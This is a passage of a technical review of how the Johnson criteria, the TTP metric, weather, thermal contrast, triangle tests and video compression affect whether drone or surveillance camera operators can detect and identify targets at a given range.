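All these numbers follow from published criteria, so a sales brochure could use any of them. The 0.75-metre size in the second row is the one Boettcher and colleagues used for a person. The result also depends on whether the target is assumed to be moving. Sjaardema and colleagues report that modellers traditionally use two-thirds of the normal N50 for a moving target, which would raise the 917 metres to 1,375.

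Sjaardema and colleagues also warn that designers of detection systems remember the rule that detection takes four pixels on the target, presumably two by two, but often forget its conditions. A buyer given only a range figure doesn't know most of those conditions, such as how large the target was, how much warmer it was than the ground, how clear the air was, or how often observers failed. A calculation for the camera alone also leaves out the compression and the radio link.

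A buyer can check a claimed recognition range by calculating how many cycles fit across the target at that distance. Suppose the data sheet for this camera gives 458 metres as the range for recognising a person. At that distance each pixel covers 12.5 centimetres, so a person 0.5 metres wide spans four pixels, or two cycles. Johnson's average for recognition is four cycles, so r is 0.5 and the success rate is 11%. The claim may be a correct application of ACQUIRE, but an operator could not tell what the person is carrying from four pixels across the body.

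### Noise and low contrast

Assessments of the predictions' accuracy differ. Ratches and colleagues report that the Army's model for thermal imagers generally predicted range in the field to within 20%, although choosing the right N50 and target size often took an expert. Donohue thought the Air Force's mission-planning software was highly unlikely to reach that accuracy with the Johnson criteria unless they were substantially modified. Both can be right if the Army's experts adjusted the figures to each situation and the software did not.

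Noise is one cause of error. Johnson gave the bar chart the same contrast as the target and concluded that his results did not depend on contrast or noise. Fred Rosell later found that observers need more cycles when noise limits the picture than when blur does. The criteria therefore overestimate range when the signal is faint relative to the noise, as in bad weather or with a poor detector.

The error can be large. Ratches and colleagues note that the Army's model predicted that soldiers could identify targets with a contrast as low as 0.2%. For its war games the Army added a rule that the contrast must exceed 2%.

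Rosell and others proposed models that took better account of noise. According to Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, these models tended to predict very high success out to the distance at which Johnson's method predicts 50% success, then a sudden drop to zero. Success in the field declines more gradually with distance, so the Army kept the Johnson criteria.

### The angle of view

Johnson's figures are for targets seen from the side. Leachtenauer reanalysed a test in which nine observers identified twelve armoured vehicles in blurred visible-light pictures. Out of 432 answers for each type of view, the observers got 65 wrong when the vehicle was side-on, 100 when it stood at an angle, and 180 when it faced towards or away from the camera.

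Part of the difference is due to size, since the side views had about 28% more lines across the vehicle. But the observers also mixed up different pairs of vehicles depending on the view, and few of the pairs they often confused from the front or rear were ones they confused from the side. A calculation that corrects only for the target's size can't account for that.

Johnson and Lawson found a similar effect with model ships in 1974, though with only one observer. Recognising a battleship took about 3 cycles from the side and from most oblique angles, but 5.5 from straight ahead.

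Observers can often identify a target from the side by its outline, but from above, as in drone video, they have to rely on smaller details inside the outline. Leachtenauer describes an experiment with overhead pictures in which observers needed about 30 scan lines (the lines that make up a television picture) across a tank to identify it reliably, and at least 45 for a mixed group of trucks and engineering vehicles. By comparison, Johnson's average for identification, combined with the probability curve, gives 90% success at 11.2 cycles, or roughly 22 lines.

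A person is also a smaller target from overhead, because the smallest visible dimension is the depth of the body instead of its width. If that depth is 30 centimetres, the distances for the example camera shrink to 550 metres for detection, 138 for recognition and 86 for identification. These are probably still too long, because they use the number of cycles that Johnson measured for targets seen from the side.

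### Detail coarser than the finest visible bars

Johnson's method rates a camera by the finest bars an observer can see through it and ignores how clearly it shows anything larger. Suppose two cameras can show bars down to 5 centimetres wide on a truck. The first shows bars of 10 and 20 centimetres in strong contrast, while the second barely shows them. The wheels, windows and edges of the truck will be much clearer through the first camera, but the Johnson criteria give both cameras the same range.

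Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, call the criteria "fundamentally flawed" for this reason. The method works best for comparing similar cameras, because a camera that shows finer bars than another of the same type usually shows coarser ones better too. In a digital camera, however, pixel spacing often determines the finest visible bars, so the calculation depends more on the number of pixels than on the quality of the picture.

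Vollmerhausen and Jacobs reported in 2004 that predictions from the Johnson criteria are generally too pessimistic for digital cameras. Observers with a sharp lens and a clean picture might therefore identify a person from beyond the predicted 143 metres. Engineers tried to fix the method with correction factors, but these could not account for software that sharpens the picture by strengthening detail that is already visible. The Army replaced the Johnson criteria with the TTP metric, which can account for this sharpening because it includes the contrast at every level of detail.

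## Predicting identification with the models that replaced Johnson

The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) metric rates a camera by how clearly an observer can see detail of every size through it, whereas Johnson's method uses only the finest bars the observer can see. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs kept the rest of Johnson's procedure, so engineers still convert the rating into a number of cycles on the target, compare it with the number observers need, and read the success rate off a curve.

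### The contrast an observer needs

The calculation starts with the naked eye's contrast threshold, the lowest contrast at which a person can see light and dark bars rather than an even grey. This threshold depends on the width of the bars, which engineers describe by spatial frequency, in cycles per milliradian. At a distance of one kilometre, five cycles per milliradian corresponds to bars 10 centimetres wide.

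A camera raises the contrast threshold because it blurs the bars before they reach the eye. With the Army's example camera, which has a 30-centimetre lens, the eye needs a contrast of 0.46% on the screen to see bars at five cycles per milliradian. The lens, detector and screen pass on only 17% of the contrast in the scene, so the bars on the target need a contrast of 0.46% / 0.17, or 2.7%.

Noise raises the threshold further, by a factor of

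√(1 + α²σ² / L²),

where σ is the strength of the noise as the eye perceives it, L is the brightness of the screen, and α is a constant. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs set α to fit 105 measurements, for which three observers looked at bar charts through image intensifiers. In the example camera, noise adds less than a tenth to the threshold. In poor light it can add far more.

### Adding up the visible detail

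The TTP metric compares the target's contrast with the threshold at every spatial frequency:

TTP = ∫ √(C / CTF(ξ)) dξ.

C is the target's contrast when its light reaches the camera, and CTF(ξ) is the contrast threshold at spatial frequency ξ. The integral covers only the frequencies at which C is above the threshold. Because of the square root, quadrupling the contrast only doubles the contribution at a given frequency.

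The table applies the formula to the example camera and a target with a contrast of 10%.

| Spatial frequency (cycles per milliradian) | Threshold | Target contrast divided by threshold | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39% | 26 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 0.37% | 27 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 0.57% | 18 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 1.1% | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.7% | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 7.2% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 23% | 0.4 | Not visible |

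Each row represents a band one cycle per milliradian wide, so the TTP value is roughly the sum of the last column, 20.6. Narrower bands give about 20. If a camera is sharper in one direction than the other, engineers calculate a value for each direction and take the geometric mean.

Suppose a second camera has the same thresholds at five and six cycles per milliradian but needs four times as much contrast as the first for coarser bars. Its first four square roots are half as large, so its TTP value is about 12. The Johnson criteria would give both cameras the same range, but the TTP metric gives the second a little under 60% of the first camera's range.

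### From the metric to a distance

The number of cycles on the target is

N = √A × TTP / R,

where A is the target's visible area in square metres and R the distance in kilometres. The probability of success is

P = r^E / (1 + r^E), where r = N / V50 and E = 1.51 + 0.24r.

For the same camera and target, the TTP metric yields about 2.7 times as many cycles as Johnson's method, so its V50 thresholds are higher than Johnson's N50 values and the two are not interchangeable.

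For a vehicle with a √A of 3 metres and a TTP value of 20, N is 60 / R. The V50 for identifying the Army's twelve tracked vehicles is 23.3, so the distance for 50% success is 60 / 23.3, or about 2.6 kilometres. For 90% success, r^E must equal 9, which requires an r of 2.75, or 64 cycles. The distance then falls to about 0.9 kilometres.

| Distance | Cycles compared with V50 | Success on the TTP curve | Success on the Johnson curve at the same ratio |
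|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 km | 0.5 times | 24% | 11% |
| 2.6 km | Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 1.7 km | 1.5 times | 68% | 82% |
| 1.3 km | 2 times | 80% | 95% |
| 0.94 km | 2.75 times | 90% | 99% |
| 0.74 km | 3.5 times | 95% | Over 99% |

The TTP curve is much flatter than the Johnson curve. If an operator identifies half the vehicles correctly at a given distance, the camera must move in to 57% of that distance to reach 90% on the Johnson curve, and to 36% on the TTP curve. A buyer who knows only the 50% range could therefore badly underestimate how much closer the camera must get for reliable identification. The 50% and 90% figures exclude lucky guesses and the mistakes people make even with clear pictures.

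The result depends heavily on the V50. These are the distances for other tasks with the same TTP value, still without haze:

| Task | Target size | V50 | 50% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell tanks, trucks and armoured personnel carriers apart | 3 m | 14.5 | 4.1 km | 1.5 km |
| Tell tracked armour, wheeled armour and trucks apart | 3 m | 16.9 | 3.6 km | 1.3 km |
| Identify nine tracked vehicles | 3 m | 20.0 | 3.0 km | 1.1 km |
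| Identify twelve tracked vehicles | 3 m | 23.3 | 2.6 km | 0.94 km |
| Choose among nine kinds of person, daytime thermal video | 0.75 m | 16 | 0.94 km | 0.34 km |
| Choose among nine kinds of person, daytime thermal still | 0.75 m | 63 | 0.24 km | 0.09 km |

The last two rows use the V50 values of Boettcher and colleagues. An operator has to bring this camera within about 340 metres of a person to make the right identification nine times out of ten, or within about 90 metres if the picture is frozen.

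Vollmerhausen and Jacobs know of no objective way to find a V50 except by experiment, although they report good estimates from careful comparison with tasks that researchers have already measured. The Army issued new values in 2007, and *Guidance on methods and parameters for Army target acquisition models* (Teaney, Reynolds and O'Connor, 2007) describes the recognition and identification experiments used to set them.

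### Haze and glare

The calculations so far assume perfectly clear air. According to Beer's law, each kilometre of air removes the same fraction of the remaining contrast. If 90% remains after one kilometre, 81% remains after two. The contrast at distance R is C₀e^(−βR), where C₀ is the contrast close to the target and β measures how murky the air is.

Ordinary cameras have a further problem, because haze scatters sunlight into the lens and brightens the whole picture. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs therefore use

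C = C₀ / (1 + S(e^(βR) − 1)).

S is the sky-to-ground ratio, the brightness of very deep haze divided by that of the ground. Under a clear sky it is about 1.4 for a desert and 5 for a forest, and under cloud it is about 25 for a forest. When S is 1, the formula reduces to Beer's law.

The next table applies it to the 3-metre vehicle and the example camera, with a contrast of 10% at the target.

| Conditions | 50% success | 90% success |
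|---|---|---|
| No haze | 2.6 km | 0.94 km |
| 90% per kilometre, S = 1 | 2.3 km | 0.90 km |
| 90% per kilometre, forest, clear sky | 1.8 km | 0.78 km |
| 90% per kilometre, forest, overcast | 1.1 km | 0.56 km |
| 40% per kilometre, S = 1 | 1.3 km | 0.67 km |
| 40% per kilometre, forest, overcast | 0.46 km | 0.27 km |

Over a forest, cloud cuts the 50% range from 1.8 to 1.1 kilometres even when the air is equally clear. The 90% range falls less because it is shorter, so the light crosses less haze. A range claim that specifies only "good visibility" leaves out the sky and the background, which can affect the range as much as the clarity of the air.

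Glare from sunlight on the operator's screen similarly lowers the contrast of bars of every width. If it halves the contrast, the 50% range without haze drops from 2.6 to about 1.8 kilometres. A hood over the screen may therefore help more than a better camera.

The distances in the table assume that nobody boosts the contrast. Boosting helps when the viewer's eyesight limits identification, but it amplifies noise along with the target. When Vollmerhausen and Jacobs had 144 vehicle pictures adjusted one by one to bring out the important details, the average contrast reached 50%. They thought an automatic process could probably reach 25%.

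### Weak thermal contrast

For a thermal imager, engineers first convert the target's apparent temperature difference into a contrast on the screen by dividing it by twice the "scene contrast temperature", the temperature difference that takes the screen from black to average brightness. The scene contrast temperature depends on how the operator has set the gain.

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs give the example of a target 2 degrees warmer than its background, seen from 4 kilometres away on a fairly humid day, when each kilometre of air transmits 70% of the thermal signal. At the camera, the difference is 0.48 degrees. If the operator has set the gain for a hot scene, with a scene contrast temperature of 10 degrees, the contrast on the screen is 0.48 divided by twice that temperature, or 2.4%. If the operator adjusts the gain for the target, the scene contrast temperature falls to 2.4 degrees and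 the contrast rises to 10%.

For a 3-metre vehicle and an imager with the thresholds in the first table, that adjustment would raise the chance of identification at 4 kilometres from about 12% to at most a third. Amplified noise would reduce the gain. An operator who confirms a target without adjusting the picture to it may therefore lose most of the available accuracy.

The temperature difference changes during the day. Metal warms and cools faster than soil, so a parked truck may be warmer than the ground in the afternoon and colder before dawn. Usually once in the morning and once in the evening, the two have the same apparent temperature. During this period, called thermal crossover, a truck with a cold engine can almost disappear from the image.

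Crossover rarely removes all contrast, because parts of a vehicle differ in temperature. The TTP model combines the average temperature difference between target and background with the variation across the target, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If a truck is on average 3 degrees warmer than the road and its surface varies by 1 degree, the combined figure is √(9 + 1), or 3.2 degrees. At crossover, when the average difference is zero, it falls to 1 degree. If the contrast on the screen falls in proportion, from 10% to 3.2%, the 50% range drops from 2.6 to 1.3 kilometres and the 90% range from 0.94 to 0.49 kilometres.

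Vollmerhausen and Jacobs rate scenes with temperature differences of 1 to 3 degrees as moderately good and those with 0.1 to 0.3 degrees as poor. *Performance Modelling of Electro-optical Devices for Military Target Acquisition* (Das and Singh, 2019) combines thermal contrast and weather in a model that uses the Johnson curve. For a tank 1.25 degrees warmer than its background, the model predicts a recognition range of about 3,500 metres in clear weather and 2,000 metres in poor weather.

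### The experiments behind the metric

To compare the TTP metric with the Johnson criteria, the Army photographed its twelve tracked vehicles from twelve directions and degraded the pictures in controlled ways. It applied blurs of different shapes and sizes to some, added noise to some, and reduced the contrast of some to as little as 2%. An average of 15 soldiers took part in each experiment, after scoring at least 95% on clear pictures.

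The Johnson predictions differed from the soldiers' success rates by 10 percentage points on average and by 32 at worst. The TTP predictions differed by 4.6 points on average and by 21 at worst. The Johnson predictions were less accurate partly because, in the noisy pictures, pixel spacing determined the finest bars that could be seen. Many pictures of different quality therefore received the same score, either 10.5 or 22 cycles, even though the soldiers did much better on some than on others.

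Two further experiments simulated digital cameras at increasing distances. The Johnson criteria were consistently too pessimistic, while the TTP predictions closely matched the results. The experiments also showed that when software enlarges a picture by repeating each pixel as a block, the edges of the blocks hide detail. At elevenfold enlargement, the model deducts 20% of the cycles for blocks but only 4% for smooth interpolation. The predicted range for the 3-metre vehicle is therefore 2.1 kilometres with blocks and 2.5 kilometres with interpolation. Some soldiers leaned back from the screen, apparently to make the blocks less distracting.

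The TTP metric also worked for kinds of noise that Johnson never tested. In one experiment, fifteen soldiers viewed simulated pictures from a camera that illuminates the target with laser pulses, which cover the picture in bright and dark specks. After correction for guesses and mistakes, they identified 81% of the vehicles at a simulated 5 kilometres in pictures without specks, 26% in pictures from a single pulse and 65% in pictures averaged over eight pulses. Across all distances, the TTP predictions accounted for about 94% of the variation in the results.

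The TTP model's largest errors came from pictures with very low contrast and little blur, in which soldiers identified vehicles more often than predicted. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs suspected a fault in the model and repeated the experiment, giving strong blur to the pictures that had previously had little. The error disappeared, which they traced to the original pictures with little blur happening to show their vehicles' distinguishing details well.

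They concluded that nobody can really predict identification without first predicting the difficulty of the task, because "the target is not in the model". The metric describes the picture, and everything about the target except its size and contrast has to come from the V50. The same twelve vehicles had a V50 of 20.8 in thermal pictures and 28 in visible ones, which reduces the range for 50% identification from 2.9 to 2.1 kilometres at the same TTP value. Using the thermal V50 for a daylight camera therefore overestimates its range by more than a third.

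### Testing a real camera with triangles

No laboratory test measures a camera's TTP value directly. *Triangle orientation discrimination* (Bijl and Valeton, 1998) lists three faults in the traditional test, which uses bars: it is unsuitable for cameras with separate pixels, its result depends on whether the bars fall on the pixels or between them, and each observer decides what counts as seeing the bars.

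They developed an alternative at the Dutch research institute TNO called triangle orientation discrimination, or TOD. Observers view a triangle through the camera and must say whether it points up, down, left or right. The researchers vary its size and contrast to find the smallest triangle that observers can judge reliably. Since every answer is right or wrong, a confident observer gains no advantage over a cautious one.

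Bijl, Reynolds and colleagues (2011) compared the test with the American data by having observers judge triangles through the same simulated cameras that soldiers had used to identify the twelve vehicles. The two sets of results agreed well overall when the vehicle was 6.3 times the size of the triangle. For a 3-metre vehicle, that means a triangle of about 48 centimetres. If observers can only just tell which way such a triangle points at 2 kilometres, that is also roughly their limit for identifying the vehicles.

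A buyer can therefore check a range claim with a few painted or heated boards and a group of observers. *Evaluation Of Triangle Orientation Discrimination For Field Testing Of Imager Performance*, a 2018 conference paper, used simulated images from a high-definition thermal camera and found the method suitable for field tests of identification range. However, the factor of 6.3 applies to those twelve vehicles, and using it for a labourer with a shovel would require a new experiment.

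The US Army's current model predicted a large increase in identification range for one thermal camera design with very small detectors and digital image processing, but the results of several field trials with triangles did not match this prediction. A triangle is a simple shape on a plain background, so processing that brings out detail on a vehicle may help less with a triangle.

### Rating scales for pictures and video

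Analysts of aerial and satellite pictures use a different measure, the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS). It runs from 0 to 9, and each level lists tasks a trained analyst could do with the picture. On the visible-light scale, an analyst can identify the spare tyre on a medium-sized truck at level 6 and the truck's registration number at level 9. Leachtenauer describes an equation that estimates the rating from the camera's resolution and other physical properties, and notes that researchers have linked the ratings to the Army's range models.

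The scale suits drone video in that its levels describe views from above. But each level generalizes about a type of object, and individual objects vary widely. Leachtenauer recounts a study in which observers tried to identify sixteen fighter and attack aircraft seen from overhead. They could identify some when the smallest visible cycle on the ground was 16 feet wide, but it had to be 2 feet wide before they could identify fourteen of them. The number of lines across the aircraft needed for identification ranged from 3 to 44.

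Video NIIRS extends the idea to moving pictures, with levels based on the movements and activities an analyst can follow. Movement matters when identifying people, who were far easier to tell apart in video than in stills in the nine-person experiment. Neither scale gives the probability that an operator will confuse two particular objects. A specification of "NIIRS 6" describes the general quality of the picture, so the buyer still has to find out whether operators can tell the targets from the confusers.

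### The models now in use

Engineers usually do these calculations with software. The US Army's current software is the Night Vision Integrated Performance Model (NV-IPM). Germany's Fraunhofer IOSB, a research institute for optics and image analysis, develops the Thermal Range Model (TRM4). Fraunhofer IOSB's *Why are models for the range performance calculation needed?* defines range as the greatest distance at which an observer can do a task with a specified probability of success.

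| Method | Result | Where the observer comes in |
|---|---|---|
| NV-IPM | Success rate at each distance | A model of the eye's contrast threshold, with V50 values from tests on people |
| TRM4 | Range for a chosen success rate | A different model of the eye, based on the smallest difference between bars that an observer notices |
| TOD | Smallest triangle that observers can judge at each contrast | Real observers, or software trained to replace them |
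| ECOMOS | Range from either TRM4 or TOD | Depends on the method chosen |
| NIIRS | Rating of a picture from 0 to 9 | An analyst's judgement, or an equation that estimates it |

The American and German models treat the camera in almost the same way. According to *A TRM4 component for the Night Vision Integrated Performance Model (NV-IPM)* (2015), they differ only in their model of human vision and in the performance measure they derive from it. If the two programs predict different ranges for the same camera, target and weather, the cause is therefore usually how they model the observer, and a more detailed camera data sheet will not resolve the difference.

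ECOMOS is a joint project of France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. *The European computer model for optronic system performance prediction (ECOMOS)* (Repasi, Bijl and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program combines both European methods, TRM4 and TOD, with MATISSE, a model of the atmosphere. TRM4 calculates the range from formulas. The TOD part simulates the camera's images, which makes it easier to include processing that no simple formula describes. The third version of TRM4 also calculates a NIIRS rating for aerial cameras.

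### Neural networks in place of observers

Tests on people are slow and expensive, so researchers have trained neural networks to judge the triangles instead. *Impact of motion blur on recognition rates of CNN-based TOD classifier models* (2023) examined how jitter and other motion blur affect such networks, and noted that the effects of many other distortions were still largely unknown. A network that handles blur better than people do would overestimate how well they can see through a shaky camera.

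*Comparison for thermal imager performance assessment* (2024) compared a triangle-judging network with YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, to test whether such a simple task can predict how well a camera serves software that recognises targets automatically. That software and the operator who checks its results may depend on different qualities of the image. With a camera that scores well, a detector could correctly flag many targets that no operator can confirm.

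More recent non-military work models the human observer more directly. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) uses a neural network to predict which of two altered pictures people will judge to be better. On one standard set of such judgements, the network reached an agreement score of 0.688, higher than every other method compared. But people can prefer a smooth, clean picture even when processing has erased a rifle's magazine from it, so predicting preferences well is not the same as predicting identification.

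*Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (2025) is more relevant to operators, because it measures image quality by the information an observer can use for a particular task. If a neural network tells military trucks from civilian ones 90% of the time, the images allow at least 90% accuracy. An operator may still score only 60% on the same images, because the network may rely on faint patterns across many pixels that a person cannot see.

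### What the models leave out

Like the Johnson curve, these models describe a group of observers, not an individual operator. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs say that accurate predictions require a group of ten to twenty people and a set of similar targets. They illustrate the average with three observers who each try to identify three vehicles. The first identifies all three correctly, the second two and the third one. The group's success rate is 67%, which matches only the second observer's rate.

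Differences between observers can matter as much as the weather. Suppose an operator needs 1.5 times as many cycles as the average observer. For the 3-metre vehicle and the example camera, that operator's 50% range is 1.7 kilometres instead of 2.6. At 2.6 kilometres, this operator identifies about one vehicle in three, although the model correctly predicts 50% for the group.

The models' predictions also depend on the conditions of the tests behind them. The pictures in the Army's recognition experiment showed vehicles from ground level or from 7 degrees above, while a drone often looks down much more steeply. The V50 from such a test may therefore be wrong for a drone even if the camera's TTP value is exact. The models also leave out search, fatigue and the influence of a box that software has already drawn around the target. They include compression only if engineers add it, for example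 as extra blur.

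## Finding what video compression removes

The range models describe the picture that leaves the camera, but a drone's radio link can rarely carry all of it. An onboard encoder therefore compresses the video, and a decoder on the ground rebuilds an approximation. Together they form a codec. H.264 is the mainstream codec, and according to Uncrewed Systems' *Video encoding*, drones that need to send sharper video are moving to its successor, H.265.

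### The bit budget

To get the data rate of uncompressed video, multiply the pixels in a frame by the frames per second and the bits per pixel. A thermal camera with 640 by 512 pixels, 30 frames per second and 14 bits per pixel produces

640 × 512 × 30 × 14 = 137.6 million bits per second.

If the link carries 3 megabits (million bits) per second, the encoder must shrink this video by a factor of 46. At 1 megabit per second, the factor is about 137. The Range Commanders Council's *Digital Motion Imagery Compression Best Practices Guide* (2012), a manual for US military test ranges, gives the same two ratios for thermal pictures of this size. Colour video from a sharper camera needs much stronger compression.

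| Video at 30 frames per second | Uncompressed, megabits per second | Compression for a 3-megabit link | Bits left per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal, 640 × 512, 14 bits | 138 | 46:1 | 0.31 |
| Colour, 640 × 480, 24 bits | 221 | 74:1 | 0.33 |
| Colour, 1280 × 720, 24 bits | 664 | 221:1 | 0.11 |
| Colour, 1920 × 1080, 24 bits | 1,493 | 498:1 | 0.05 |

If the link's capacity were divided evenly across the picture, each block of 8 by 8 pixels would get about 20 bits per frame in the thermal video and 3 bits in the sharpest colour video. The encoder instead uses almost no bits for parts of the picture that stay the same and most of them for parts that change.

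### How a codec saves data

Some detail disappears before compression begins. The common versions of H.264 accept only 256 shades per pixel, while a 14-bit thermal camera distinguishes 16,384. If software scales the whole range evenly, it merges every 64 neighbouring shades into one. In a scene that spans 50 degrees from coldest to hottest point, each remaining shade covers about 0.2 degrees, so a target 0.1 degrees warmer than the road may appear in the same shade as the road.

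Compression next removes colour detail, because the eye is less sensitive to it than to brightness. The common versions of H.264 keep the brightness of every pixel but only one colour for each square of two by two pixels, which halves the data. With the Army's example camera at 3 kilometres, each pixel covers 20 centimetres and each colour sample covers 40. The 33-centimetre-wide arms of a red cross on an ambulance roof are narrower than one colour sample, so the red bleeds into the white around it. Its shape may still be visible, because the cross is also darker than the roof.

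The encoder then cuts the picture into blocks and describes each one as a mixture of standard patterns, from an even grey to fine stripes and checks. This step, the frequency transform, loses almost no information. The loss comes from quantisation, in which the encoder divides the strength of each pattern by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. With a step of 20, a pattern of strength 47 becomes 2, which the decoder restores as 40, while a pattern of strength 9 becomes 0 and is lost from the block.

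Compression removes small, faint objects first because their patterns are weak. In a block of 8 by 8 pixels, a single pixel that is 20 shades brighter than its surroundings produces no pattern stronger than 5, so an encoder with a step of 20 removes it. The pixel would have to differ from its surroundings by about 42 of the 256 shades for the encoder to keep it. A patch of 4 by 4 pixels that is 20 shades brighter changes the block's average pattern by 40, so the encoder keeps it.

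Prediction between frames saves the most data. For each block, the encoder looks for a similar block in an earlier frame, sends the shift between the two, and then transforms and quantises only the difference. This works well for an empty road. But if a man four pixels wide walks through a block that is otherwise road, copying the road from the earlier frame takes few bits, and only the difference contains the man. If that difference rounds to zero, his image smears, lags behind his true position or fades out.

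On a link with a fixed bit rate, the encoder uses a larger quantization step when the scene becomes harder to compress, which removes more detail. The Range Commanders Council lists grass, trees, shimmering water and camera noise among things that use up bits. The same truck can therefore look worse beside a windblown hedge than on bare tarmac, even with the same camera, distance and link.

### The Hughes experiment

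In the late 1970s the US Army was developing a reconnaissance drone and expected an enemy to jam its video. A signal that uses less bandwidth is harder to jam, so the Army wanted to know how far it could compress the picture. *Video Bandwidth Reduction/Compression Research for the Army Remotely Piloted Vehicle System* (Agin, Hershberger and Lukosevicius, 1980) reports a test with twelve observers at the Hughes Aircraft Company.

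The researchers placed photographs of model vehicles into aerial photographs of open country and passed the combined images through a compression unit that produced pictures of 256 by 262 pixels. Each vehicle first appeared three television lines high. The researchers then magnified the picture in steps, to a vehicle height of up to 47 lines, until the observer had found the vehicle and identified it as a tank, an armoured personnel carrier, a self-propelled gun, a truck or a jeep. Six observers saw single vehicles and six saw groups of ten.

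| Bits per pixel | Compression | Lines needed to detect | Lines needed to recognise | Recognition distance, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 to 1.6 | None to 3.75:1 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 7.5:1 | 7.5 | 13.2 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 15:1 | 12.5 | 22.3 | 42% |

The last column follows from the number of lines needed to recognise a vehicle. Agin and colleagues concluded that the Army could compress video to about 2 bits per pixel without appreciable loss. *Effects of Video Bandwidth Compression Processing on Operator Performance*, which apparently describes the same experiment, reports that recognition became significantly worse at 7.5:1 compression and detection at 15:1.

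The averages understate how much compression hinders an operator who is checking one truck. Observers detected groups of ten vehicles at little more than three lines, and compression had no effect on this. But at 0.4 bits per pixel they found only 76% of single vehicles, even at the highest magnification. The angle of view mattered about as much as compression. Averaged over all compression levels, observers needed 9.1 lines to recognise a vehicle from the side and 16.7 when it stood at 45 degrees.

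The 2 bits per pixel figure does not apply to modern codecs. The Hughes unit compressed each frame separately, while H.264 builds most of each frame from earlier ones and can give usable video at a tenth of a bit per pixel or less. The general pattern still applies to modern codecs: compression barely affects operators' performance over a wide range, then performance drops steeply, starting at lighter compression for single vehicles than for groups.

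### Motion and faint detail

The Hughes pictures were stills, so they could not show the effect of camera motion. For *Visual acuity and contrast sensitivity with compressed motion video*, Bijl and de Vries (2009) filmed triangles against a complex background with a camera that stood still or turned at 1 or 2 degrees per second, which shifted the picture by 4.1 or 8.1 pixels per frame. Observers judged which way each triangle pointed in video that was either uncompressed or compressed with MPEG-2, an older codec, to 4, 2 or 1 megabits per second.

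The size of the smallest triangle that observers could judge hardly changed under any combination of motion and compression, but observers needed much more contrast when the camera moved and the compression was strong. Bijl and de Vries suggest that MPEG-2 sacrifices contrast to preserve fine detail.

Such a picture could easily mislead an operator, because a truck's sharp outline suggests that the video is good even when the fainter folds of its canvas cover have disappeared. The motion in the test was modest. At 3 kilometres and 30 frames per second, the picture from the Army's example camera shifts by 4.1 pixels per frame when its aim point moves along the ground at about 25 metres per second. Holding the camera steady for a few seconds before confirming may therefore bring back detail that is lost while the picture is moving.

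Agin and colleagues had found that contrast made no significant difference to recognition, regardless of compression. The two results are compatible because even the faintest vehicles in the Hughes test differed from the background by about a fifth in brightness, and nothing in the picture moved.

### Telling a gun from a phone in H.264 video

The most useful test of a current codec comes from police and rescue work. For *Video Quality Tests for Object Recognition Applications* (2010), the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) showed short clips to 37 people with experience in public safety. Each clip contained one of seven objects: a gun, an electroshock weapon, a radio, a mug, a drinks can, a torch or a mobile phone. Either the object lay on a pedestal or a person carried it past the camera. Viewers saw each clip once and had to choose which of the seven objects it showed.

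The table gives the share of correct answers, adjusted for lucky guesses, for video of 640 by 480 pixels. In the "small" clips, a gun on the pedestal covered 78 pixels and the phone covered 23.

| Object and light | 128 kilobits per second | 512 kilobits | 1,536 kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, still, daylight | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Large, carried, daylight | 91% | 98% | 98% |
| Small, still, daylight | 81% | 91% | 93% |
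| Small, carried, daylight | 65% | 83% | 82% |
| Large, still, dim light | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Large, carried, dim light | 46% | 82% | 89% |
| Large, still, near darkness | 33% | 74% | 83% |
| Large, carried, near darkness | 22% | 53% | 55% |

At 128 kilobits per second, a compression ratio of about 1,700:1, viewers could still name nearly every large object in daylight. The same bit rate ruined the picture of a carried object in dim light. In the daylight clips, carried objects also appeared smaller than still ones because the camera had a wider view. The view stayed the same in the indoor clips, so the drop there from 76% for still objects to 46% for carried ones came from the movement and the way the person held the object.

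The right-hand column shows that in near darkness, tripling the bit rate from 512 kilobits per second raised the score for carried objects only from 53% to 55%. Above 512 kilobits per second, the limit comes from the light and the camera, which a better link can't improve.

*Recorded-Video Quality Tests for Object Recognition Tasks* (2011) repeated the test with 38 viewers who could pause, rewind and step through each clip. Replay partly made up for the heaviest compression. At the lowest bit rate, in a smaller picture format of 352 by 288 pixels, the score for large objects carried in bright light rose from 86% to 93%. But replay gave no significant advantage when the object was small, moving or badly lit. An operator replaying a compressed clip of a distant man usually faces at least one of those conditions.

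Viewers also did better with the smaller format than the larger one in some of the worst conditions. In the live test, they named 80% of the still objects in near darkness at 256 kilobits per second in the small format, but only 56% in the large one. DHS could not explain the difference. One likely reason is that the small format has a third as many pixels, so each pixel gets three times as many bits. Shrinking the picture probably also averages out some of the noise that would otherwise use up bits. For small objects carried in daylight, the larger format was better, by 75% to 61%. That fits an earlier finding in *Bandwidth Compression* (Swistak, 1979) that loss of resolution was the most critical element for observers.

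Cropping avoids this trade-off. If the encoder sends only the quarter of the frame around the nominated truck, the truck stays at the same resolution and each pixel gets four times as many bits, but the operator can no longer see the surroundings. *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision* (2026) is a pilot study of a related idea, which is to add separate still images of selected regions to H.265 video.

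The DHS percentages combine all seven objects, so they do not show how often viewers mistook a phone for a gun. As in the nine-person experiment, the viewers had no "cannot tell" option.

### Why the compression ratio says little

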